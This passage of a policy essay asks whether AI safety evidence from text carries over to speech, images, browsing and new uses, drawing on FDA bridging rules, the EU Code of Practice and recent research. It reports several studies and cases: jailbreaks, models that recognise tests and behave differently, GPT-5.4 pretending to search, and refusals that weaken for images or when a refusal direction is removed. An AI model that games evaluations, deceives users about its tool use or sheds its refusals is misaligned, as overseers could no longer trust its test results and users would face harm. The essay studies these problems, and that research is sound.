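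The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a recruitment tool that adjusts its rankings in response to feedback better than an assistant that gains speech. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification may be more useful to a developer adding speech, because it excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. But Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. He also argues that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and lists new data modalities and external tools among the changes that could affect compliance.

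The larger difference from FDA's system is that providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III. They can therefore plan a change, choose the tests and set the pass mark without anyone else accepting them beforehand.

### Trigger points in the Code and in company frameworks

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to testing at trigger points they choose in advance. They must describe and justify these points in a written safety framework. Under Measure 1.2, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, whenever a model reaches one. If the results are worrying, they must test more thoroughly or do a full risk assessment.

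The Code's examples of trigger points include the passage of time, the amount of computing power used in training, who has access to the model, and its "affordances", meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. Giving the model a browser or opening it to a new group of users could therefore count as a trigger. New kinds of input aren't among the examples. Measure 3.2 requires a full assessment to cover the modalities relevant to the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that adding speech will prompt an assessment.

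The Code's risk thresholds, like its benchmarks for comparing models, could miss a drop in refusals. For the main large-scale risks, companies must define risk levels by what a model can do, but they can choose whether to include how it tends to behave.

Companies' own frameworks have also mostly used gains in capability to trigger new tests. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Neither made a new kind of input a trigger by itself. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 went further by covering "significant new features" that made an existing safety report no longer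 reasonably applicable. Speech and browsing could both qualify, but OpenAI would decide whether they did.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

Critics object that a plan can cover only the changes its authors thought of. In an FDA example, a maker retrains a hospital monitor to make it more sensitive and discovers that the monitor can now predict when a patient will become unstable. The maker can't advertise this ability without another submission. Similarly, a language model trained on audio might learn to infer a speaker's health or mood, although nobody had listed that as a change.

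Supporters can reply that anything outside the plan goes back to ordinary review, so the developer loses time but users lose no protection. This is a good answer if the developer notices the new ability, but it helps less when a planned change passes every agreed test and then causes a harm that none of them covered. In Schnurr's hospital example, the update that disrupts another system's alarms was part of an agreed plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes a related problem for companies that build medical products on someone else's model. The model's maker can retrain it and change how the product behaves, even if the company has changed nothing.

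Monitoring after release is the obvious remedy, which makes its absence from the public summaries of radiology devices worrying.

Agreed tests can also go out of date. Users keep finding new ways around refusals, so an assistant that resists the tricks known in January may fail against those found by June. A developer that knows the exact test requests might train its model on them, deliberately or not. The sensible solution is to agree on the method and the pass mark in advance but write new requests for each test. The plan could also have an expiry date.

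### Companies that rewrite their own rules

A company that wrote its own framework can change it. Anthropic first promised to test its models every three months, then extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the list of attackers that its security measures had to stop. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment to stop training a model if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

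Defenders reply that if nobody could revise a framework, its original mistakes would remain. The move to six months may well have produced better tests. The Code also makes changes harder to hide, because companies must record how and why they changed a framework and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it. They must also review the framework at least once a year.

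These duties are useful, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve the new version. The FDA also lets makers change their plans, and the protection comes from its power to reject the changes. Without someone who has that power, advance agreement mostly helps outsiders see when a company has lowered its standards.

### The assistant under a plan

If the developer adds speech by transcribing it, the model still receives text but from a new source, so the change resembles the new phone cameras. The developer and the reviewer could agree on a paired test before anyone builds the feature. They might require that the refusal rate for spoken requests be at most half a percentage point below the original 99 percent for typed ones.

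If the result were 97 percent, speech would stay switched off. The testers could repeat the test if they had used a broken microphone. But if the speech recogniser had garbled certain accents, the fault would lie in the change itself, and the developer would have to improve the recogniser and then pass the test on fresh recordings, if the plan allowed a second attempt.

The claim about people in crisis also needs a plan, although a pass mark is harder to choose. The two sides could at least agree beforehand on who rates the replies and what counts as a safe one. If they had agreed that clinicians would rate the replies and the developer later used another AI model to save money, the result wouldn't count.

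An audio encoder trained together with the language model is closer to the thermal camera. The model would receive a new type of signal, and its refusals of typed requests might also change, so a reviewer following the FDA's approach would probably want a separate review.

The browser changes what the assistant is for, so it wouldn't fit into an FDA-style plan. The Code's trigger points might prompt some quick tests, but the developer would still need a proper assessment of browsing. After that, a plan could work well for smaller changes, such as support for another type of web form.

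Moving the assistant into student counselling resembles offering a version of the skin software to patients. FDA allows a plan to improve a device for a subgroup of its original users, so the developer could plan better crisis replies for students who already use the assistant. Offering the assistant as part of a counselling service would need a new review, even if the code had not changed.

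## The view that drug and device rules do not fit AI

Predicates, bridging studies, new indications and change control plans come from medicine, and some critics think they are a poor guide to AI. Regulators can apply the results of a drug trial in adults to children because adults' and children's bodies work in broadly similar ways. The critics doubt that language models are as regular. Many of these critics are mainly arguing against government licences for AI, but their points also apply to a developer that voluntarily relies on old evidence.

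### Fixed chemistry and unpredictable models

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that interact across a nearly endless range of inputs. Lyons therefore thinks a safety certificate for a model would reassure people without good reason.

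A pharmacologist who knows what 10 mg and 20 mg of a drug do can usually make a good guess about 15 mg. Developers have no such scale for requests, and they could not have predicted from the design of OpenAI's o3 which wording of the pyrotechnics question it would refuse.

Defenders of medical rules reply that drug regulators didn't start out with this knowledge either. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced AI models, cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine. In 1937 its maker checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress began to require evidence of safety the next year. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA's demands then made companies do the research that revealed how drugs work. Doctors also use some drugs without fully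 understanding how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate its mechanism.

This reply is good only up to a point. Trials can show that a drug works even when nobody knows why, but regulators need some understanding of the drug before they let a company skip a trial in new patients. The critics' argument is therefore strong against shortcuts such as exposure matching, but much weaker against testing in the new setting.

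### Users who look for failures

A refusal rate is an average over requests that a tester chose, but attackers choose their own. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, and some requests will fail however often the attacker rewords them.

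Anthropic's Claude Fable had a problem of this kind in 2026. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and been assured that it was safe. Another company then claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals. The White House imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model down for weeks before bringing it back with new safeguards.

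Drug regulators have more experience with misuse than this argument suggests. When a company says its opioid tablets resist tampering, FDA expects laboratories to try to crush and dissolve them. Endo made its Opana ER painkiller tablets harder to crush, but later data showed that people who misused the drug had shifted from snorting it to injecting it. FDA linked the injections to an HIV outbreak and in 2017 asked Endo to withdraw the drug.

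Jailbreaks spread more easily because anyone can copy text. Still, a bridging study can include attackers. The developer could give them as much time and help to attack the system through speech as they had when typing, and report their findings separately from the average results.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model can often recognize that it is being tested rather than in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that needn't imply consciousness. The question for a safety case is whether the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

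In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real users. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, often revealed that a record came from a test.

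In the reasoning they write before an answer, models sometimes mention that they suspect a test, but they can also recognise one without mentioning it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite Anthropic's finding that internal signs of recognition appeared in about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and under 1 percent of real conversations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could detect the difference between tests and real use in the internal activity of every model they studied. This difference was present before developers trained the models to follow instructions.

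Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, and less common when they added reasoning about being in a test.

Experiments that alter a model's internals are harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the small units inside a network, whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was in a test. When they held 5,000 of those neurons at their usual level, the share of replies that mentioned tests fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model, to at most 1.4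 percent.

Refusals also fell, including on questions where one model, QwQ-32B, never mentioned a test with or without the change. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons lowered its refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 percent. But the chosen neurons also contributed directly to refusal, which explained about half of the overall fall in refusals. The missing remarks about tests explained another 4 to 10 percent, leaving at most 39 to 47 percent that unspoken awareness could explain. Earlier experiments that pushed a model's internal activity away from "test" may therefore have weakened refusal directly and overstated the effect of awareness.

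Other results suggest the effect varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals when a model suspected a test, but this was a correlation that differed from prompt to prompt.

A bridging study is itself a test, so it inherits the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as a model's score in test-like conditions minus its score in conditions like real use. If *E* stands for that difference in refusal rates, then:

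real gap between typing and speech = measured gap + (*E* for speech − *E* for typing)

If the model is equally over-cautious in typed and spoken tests, the last two terms cancel, so a paired test measures the gap correctly even though both measured refusal rates are too high. But suppose the assistant refuses 99 percent of typed requests both in tests and in real use. The spoken tests use computer-generated voices, which the model recognises, so it refuses 98.5 percent of spoken requests in the test and only 97 percent in real use. The study would measure a gap of half a percentage point when the real gap was two points, so speech would pass a test that allowed a half-point drop.

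Bad results are still informative because a dangerous answer in a test shows that the model can give one, but a test that turns up no dangerous answers is weaker evidence of safety.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Patients and doctors may act differently if they know who is getting the drug, so trials hide this from them. Car regulators faced a closer parallel when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its laboratory tests.

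Developers can make their tests more realistic in a similar way. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A simpler check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for Beam, except in its jailbreak test, and notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A reviewer could ask for this comparison separately for typed and spoken input.

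A developer that hasn't launched a speech feature has no real spoken conversations to replay. Realistic tests in the new setting are the most important ones for a bridging study, but this lack of data also makes them the hardest to build.

### A population of conversations

A drug company can define the patients its trial is about, such as adults with Crohn's disease, and recruit some of them, but nobody has a list of possible conversations with an AI system to sample from. Each message also depends on the reply before it, and a new feature changes what people ask. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA raised similar doubts in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its traditional method of testing a representative sample.

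One reply is to treat recent use as the population. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about a tool. When the rate of one kind changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

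The predictions were sometimes far off. GPT-5.4 used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and it did this 21 times as often as the method had predicted. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. They also warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, and that they haven't shown the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities. Past conversations are therefore useful when a model is updated within an existing product, but they represent a new input or tool much less well.

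FDA is considering a different solution, based on how hospitals judge doctors. Nobody tests a medical student on every possible patient. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a device would take an exam covering areas such as clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, followed by some testing in real or realistic clinical work. The weakness is that leading AI systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, as *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, whereas a doctor who passes hard exams can usually handle easier tasks too.

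*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes instead that an institution could rely on an AI output only for the people and settings that its evidence covers. This suits software that looks for eye disease in photographs, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that will discuss any topic.

### Products that change faster than reviews

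Delay can be deadly in medicine too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the essay, FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Doctors could prescribe propranolol off-label in the meantime, but the delay in approving it for new uses was still harmful.

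AI products change much faster than drugs, and the Cato Institute notes that FDA reviews of devices can take up to a year. Safety evidence can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing the instructions given to the model.

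The speed argument is strong against waiting for a regulator, but a developer can run many bridging tests automatically in days.

### Whether an agency could approve AI models

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether a government could license advanced models only after their developers had run required experiments. They see several problems. A model is harder to define as a product than a pill, because other companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Regulators may not know which harms to look for, and some harms could spread well beyond the user. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that build, adapt and sell the system. But they don't rule out licensing in the future, and they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

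*Certified Safe*, also from 2024, proposes copying aircraft certification instead. The regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements during training, and the developer would run experiments to meet each one. However, it concedes part of the critics' case by acknowledging that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments are major challenges.

FDA's discussion paper partly answers Carpenter and Ezell, at least for medical products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA information that device makers could then use. The agency doesn't seem to intend a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. These are only proposals, and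 RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

The US government has rejected formal licensing for general-purpose models. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a June 2026 executive order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Cato Institute argues that the Fable episode amounted to licensing anyway. It opposes an FDA for AI, but concedes that the FDA must at least give technical reasons tied to specific risks.

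These objections are mainly about who decides whether safety evidence carries over. Even without a regulatory agency, a developer would still have to judge whether its tests on typed input are evidence of how the system handles speech.

### What the critics would use instead

Lyons prefers limited releases, lawsuits and standards that companies develop from experience. He points to Anthropic, which first released its Mythos model only to a small group of companies that could use it to improve their cyber defences. Other common proposals are monitoring and incident reporting. Drug and device regulators already use versions of all these tools alongside extrapolation.

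| Alternative | Medical version | Main weakness on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Small trials come before large ones | The first users still face unknown risks |
| Monitoring | Companies run follow-up studies after approval | It often finds harm only after someone is hurt |
| Incident reporting | FDA keeps a database of adverse events | Many people never report a problem |
| Liability | Patients can sue over inadequate drug warnings | Victims may struggle to prove the cause |

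FDA approval sometimes protects a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked many lawsuits over devices with full premarket approval, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug warning that FDA had approved. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) doubts that penalties after the fact are enough, because large technology firms often treat fines as a normal cost. A company has a stronger reason to comply if it can't sell its product without approval.

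The FDA may move closer to the critics' position. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade for some devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

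### The assistant without bridging rules

For speech, the critics would probably want the developer to have attackers try to break the assistant, then release it to a small group of adults and expand access if nothing went wrong. The first conversations would also give the developer real spoken requests to replay in later tests.

But a small release is a poor way to detect a drop in refusals. Suppose the text assistant has a million users who send 10,000 seriously harmful requests a month. If 5,000 people try speech and behave similarly, they will send about 50 such requests a month. At a refusal rate of 97 percent instead of 99, the assistant would give roughly one extra harmful answer a month, and the developer might easily miss it. A paired test with thousands of recorded requests would be much more likely to find the drop, provided the model didn't detect the test and respond differently.

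The critics have a stronger case with the browser, because little of the evidence from typed chat carries over to it. Even so, the developer could start testing on simulated websites instead of live ones. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the software tools that another was using. When the imitating model had enough background information, a third model did little better than chance at picking out the real session. They tried this only on coding work by OpenAI's own staff, so web pages written by strangers could be harder to imitate.

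Incident reports would be a weak safeguard in the student counselling service, since a student who gets a bad answer in a crisis may never tell anyone. A lawsuit would come too late to help that student. The critics would do better to start with a pilot in which counsellors read every conversation, which supporters of bridging studies would also recommend.

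## Does safe behaviour in text carry over to images and speech?

Paired tests have given different results for images and speech. Models refuse far fewer harmful requests when a picture is included, even if the request's meaning stays the same. Newer speech models refuse openly harmful requests about as often as they do in text, but some handle other risks much worse in speech. Studies of the models' internals suggest that refusals in all these settings depend on something the model learned from text, which raises the question of why it so often fails for pictures.

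### The same requests with and without a picture

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, tested four open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two commercial ones on 972 harmful requests from a public test set. They gave each model every request both as text alone and as text with an image.

| Model | Refused in text | Refused with an image | Fall in percentage points | Share of refusals lost |
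|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

The falls average 31.6 percentage points for the open models. A fall in percentage points can understate how much more often a model fails to refuse. GPT-5.4-mini failed to refuse about 17 of every 100 typed requests and 43 of every 100 requests with an image, 2.5 times as many.

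A picture could make a request vaguer, in which case a lower refusal rate would be reasonable. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judge whether the two versions of each harmful request expressed the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini rated 97 percent of the pairs as matching, and Gemini-3-Flash 98 percent. Human judges would have been more convincing, since both models were also being tested. But when the open models didn't refuse, 83 to 98 percent of their replies dealt at least partly with the harmful request, so they had mostly understood it.

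On average, only 61 percent of those replies dealt with the request fully rather than partly, so the fall in refusals probably overstates the rise in seriously harmful answers. The rates in text are also well below the 99 percent in the running example, so the developer can't predict the rate for images by subtracting 26 points from its own figure and would have to run the test.

### Audio and video

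In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from a different set of 972 harmful requests and made 24 versions of each, using text, images, video, audio and combinations of them. They tested 11 models that accept all these inputs. A model that misunderstands a request may give a harmless answer by accident, so they counted only replies to inputs that the model could describe correctly.

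Every model became less safe as the inputs combined more modalities. The table shows how often four of them gave harmful replies.

| Model | One modality | Text with a picture, video or audio | Text and audio with a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25% | 9.34% | 11.28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.83% | 19.76% | 27.54% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.06% | 36.84% | 36.57% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.63% | 47.28% | 60.17% |

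The first column averages results for text, images, video and audio, each used alone, so it isn't a baseline for text. Pan and colleagues give a text baseline only for MiniCPM-o 2.6. That model gave harmful replies to 15.6 percent of requests in text, 49.8 percent in the audio version they compared, and 62.3 percent in the image version.

Results on simple inputs were a poor guide to results on complex ones. Gemini 3 Pro looks slightly safer than its predecessor on single modalities, but on the most complex inputs it gave harmful replies more than twice as often, so it is risky to treat an older model as a safe reference. VITA-1.5 had one of the best results in the first column but failed on more than a third of the mixed inputs.

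### Speech

The newest matched tests of speech are more encouraging about refusals. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech models in English and Chinese, counting versions that reason before answering as separate models. The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of openly harmful requests, and moving from text to speech made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5 percent on typed English requests to 92.1 percent on clear speech. When the researchers added persistent attempts to get around refusals, safety fell sharply in speech and even more in text.

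But the same models didn't protect secrets equally well. In one test, the user mentioned a credential, such as a password or account number, and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. Gemini-3-Pro leaked the credential in 23.9 percent of typed conversations, 77.7 percent of those in clear speech and 81.2 percent of those with varied voices and background sounds. The test is strict, because it counts repeating a credential to the person who supplied it as a leak, but the large difference between text and speech still needs an explanation. The open models' leak rates changed little, mainly because they already leaked 67 to 82 percent of the credentials in text.

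A developer therefore needs a paired test for each safety claim. If the assistant in the running example refused 99 percent of harmful requests in both text and speech, that would be good evidence about refusals but no evidence about passwords.

Smaller studies also find mixed results. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi4 gave more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2 gave more to text, though neither difference was large. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that a model's average rate of unsafe answers can hide higher rates for some types of harm. With audio input, most models gave unsafe answers less often than their own average on physical and financial harm, but tended to give them more often on privacy and psychological harm. This should concern developers of assistants that people may talk to in a crisis.

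Speech models also refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that they did this less when given a written description of the background to the request, and generally more when given instructions emphasising safety. A developer using stricter instructions to raise a low refusal rate for harmful spoken requests would therefore have to test harmless ones too.

### Why refusals fail on images

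Researchers can treat the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model as a point in space. Earlier work on text models found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in this space. When the point for a request lies far enough along the direction, the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues investigated whether this still works when the request includes an image:

1. They recorded the points for harmless typed requests and for harmful typed requests that the model had refused. The main difference between the two groups gave them the refusal direction.
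2. They took 20 harmless requests with images and pushed each one along this direction until the model refused it. The typical push needed was their estimate of the refusal boundary for images. They repeated this with harmless typed requests to find the boundary for text.
3. They then pushed 50 other harmless image requests by the same amount in three directions. Pushing towards refusal made the models refuse 68 to 92 percent of them. Pushing the opposite way made them refuse at most 8 percent, and pushing in an unrelated direction at most 18 percent.
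4. Finally, they checked where harmful requests fell without any push. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92 percent of the typed ones lay beyond the boundary, but only 43 percent of those with images did. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the share fell from 89 to 52 percent. In the two LLaVA models it fell from about 32 percent to almost nothing.

The third step is the best evidence that the mechanism still works, because the researchers caused refusals rather than finding a correlation. The fourth step explains the low refusal rates, since many harmful requests with images don't get far enough along the direction to trigger a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models to move such requests past the boundary, the average refusal rate for harmful image requests rose to 99 percent, and the models lost less than 2 percent of their performance on ordinary tasks.

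The direction is the same for text and images, but the boundary is different, and the researchers had to estimate it separately for each. Someone who knew only the text boundary couldn't have predicted which image requests the model would refuse.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) also applied a refusal direction from text to images, using it to strengthen refusals while three models described safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers the models refused more of the unsafe pictures, so the direction carried over. But the models also became more inclined to refuse safe pictures, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the intervention made the model refuse 96.4 percent of the safe requests.

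To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues showed the models randomly coloured images with no content. They averaged the resulting points and subtracted the average from the point for each real picture. Unsafe pictures then lay closer to typed requests the models had refused, and safe pictures lay closer to ones they had accepted. A method that builds on this correction made five models safer without using any harmful images for training.

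The two studies seem to disagree, since one finds that harmful image requests fall short of refusal and the other finds that all images lean towards it. They used different models and tasks, but both results could also arise if a picture shifts the model's representation by a large amount unrelated to harm. This would move the boundary and make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

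Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied a harder case, in which the text is harmless and the danger becomes clear only from the image. In a pilot test, 98.3 percent of replies were safe when the text expressed the danger, and 53.3 percent were safe when the image did. This isn't the same kind of paired test as Zhang's, because the model has to combine the text and the image to recognise the danger.

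Xiao and colleagues then read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL. In 37 percent, the reply showed no sign that the model had detected the risky part of the picture. In the other 63 percent, the model responded to the risky object but didn't treat it as a safety matter. In one case, it identified a firearm and gave advice about it. Better vision alone wouldn't fix most of these failures. A direction taken from harmful text again made refusals more likely, although it usually affected harmless requests too.

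They also report that harmful words received 16 percent of the model's attention to text, while harmful parts of images received only 3 percent of its attention to images. This comparison is unfair, and so weak evidence, because models usually divide an image into many more tokens than they do a short sentence.

### Where refusals of spoken requests come from

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, examined five speech models, each made by adding audio input to a text model that already had safety training. They used 588 harmful requests read aloud by a computer voice, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. For every request, they measured how strongly the first token of the reply leaned towards refusal.

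In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the refusal direction from a middle layer of the language model lowered this score by 7.1, while removing the equivalent direction where audio enters the language model lowered it by only 0.013. A refusal direction found using text alone was 99 percent as effective on speech as one found using speech. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 73 percent. The model seems to refuse spoken requests mostly by using what it learned from text.

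The direction may partly reflect phrasing, because the harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones didn't. With more natural harmless requests, the effect fell from 7.1 to 1.79. The score also doesn't reliably predict what a model writes. Removing the direction turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of the refusals by another model, DeSTA. The study excluded a sixth speech model because it refused almost nothing, so a developer can't assume that a speech model will inherit refusals.

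### What a shared mechanism is worth to a regulator

E11A asks whether a drug works the same way in adults and children. If a regulator asked the developer of Qwen2.5-VL whether refusals work the same way for text and images, the developer could answer, on Zhang's evidence, that they mostly do. Yet the model fails to refuse half of the harmful image requests, because images activate the shared refusal mechanism too weakly. Similarly, a drug may act on the same receptor in adults and children but fail in children because too little of it reaches the receptor.

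The regulator should therefore also ask how often harmful requests activate the mechanism. The share of harmful requests beyond the refusal boundary is perhaps the closest AI equivalent of a drug level in the blood. In the two stronger open models, this share matched the refusal rate fairly well. In Qwen2.5-VL, 43 percent of harmful image requests were beyond the boundary and the model refused 50 percent. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 52 and 49 percent.

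However, this measurement can't replace a paired test. The developer has to estimate a new boundary for each modality and then run harmful requests in that modality, so it could just count the refusals instead. Outside researchers also can't make the measurement on commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini without access to the models' internals.

Its main use is to show what kind of repair is needed. If the mechanism works but harmful images don't activate it, a modest amount of extra training may be enough. It also helps the developer identify which later changes could be dangerous. If refusals of spoken requests depend on the underlying text model, as Foo and Lee's results suggest, updating that model could weaken them even if the audio parts don't change, so the developer would need to repeat the speech tests.

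### Safety classifiers and knowledge that doesn't transfer

Many products also use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe, like the filter in the running example. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that safety training can carry over to a new modality. They trained each version of their classifier on three of four modalities and tested it on the fourth.

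The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe content a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Average of all four | 77.5 | 75.8 |

Leaving a modality out of the safety training lowered scores by less than two points on average. (Zhu and colleagues report averages of 81.8 and 79.4, which omit audio.) But the classifier started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which could already process all four modalities, so only the safety training was new to it. A developer that adds an audio encoder to a text model has less reason to expect the same result. One of the two audio tests also consisted of text requests read aloud by software, which probably made the transfer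 easier. Despite the small gap, the classifier's score of 65 for audio means that it misses a lot of unsafe content, raises many false alarms, or both.

In the same study, Zhu and colleagues tested a classifier outside its intended use. Llama Guard 3 Vision is meant to check conversations that include images, but they gave it images alone. It labelled every image as safe, yet its accuracy was still 64 percent because most of the images were harmless. A reviewer who saw only that figure could easily miss that the classifier had flagged none of the harmful images.

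Pan and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 extra safety training and found that the gains in one modality partly carried over to others. Training on one set of text examples cut harmful replies from 15.6 to 5.7 percent in text, from 49.8 to 26.8 percent in the audio version, and from 62.3 to 40.5 percent in the image version. Training on examples with images cut the image figure to 13.6 percent and the audio figure to 16.9 percent, although none of the examples included audio. Text-only training therefore left the model much less safe on images than training that included them.

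A model can also learn to draw something accurately and remain almost unable to describe it in words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. About 6 percent of the checked details were wrong in the drawings, compared with 45 percent in the descriptions. The researchers then taught two smaller models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than guessing when asked about a person's hair or eyes.

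Aerni and colleagues also tested what this could mean for safety, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. They trained a model, in text only, to refuse requests for such pictures. The model could still draw them, and it refused 89 percent of requests that used ordinary words but only 24 percent of those that used a rare name it had learned earlier. Because they had deliberately taught it the rare name, the experiment shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

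These results are compatible with Zhu's. A classifier only has to recognise harm in content it is given, while Aerni's models had to recall something they had learned in another form, and recognition seems to transfer better than recall. Tests of an assistant's text reveal little about the images it can produce, so a developer adding image generation should be especially careful.

### What developers test, and what converted tests miss

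OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, describes an early attempt to reuse text tests for speech. OpenAI had its Voice Engine software read existing test requests aloud, played the recordings to the model, and scored the words of its replies. It assessed how a reply sounded only when a test required it. This method takes little work and makes it easy to compare the model's replies to speech and text, since every spoken request has a text version.

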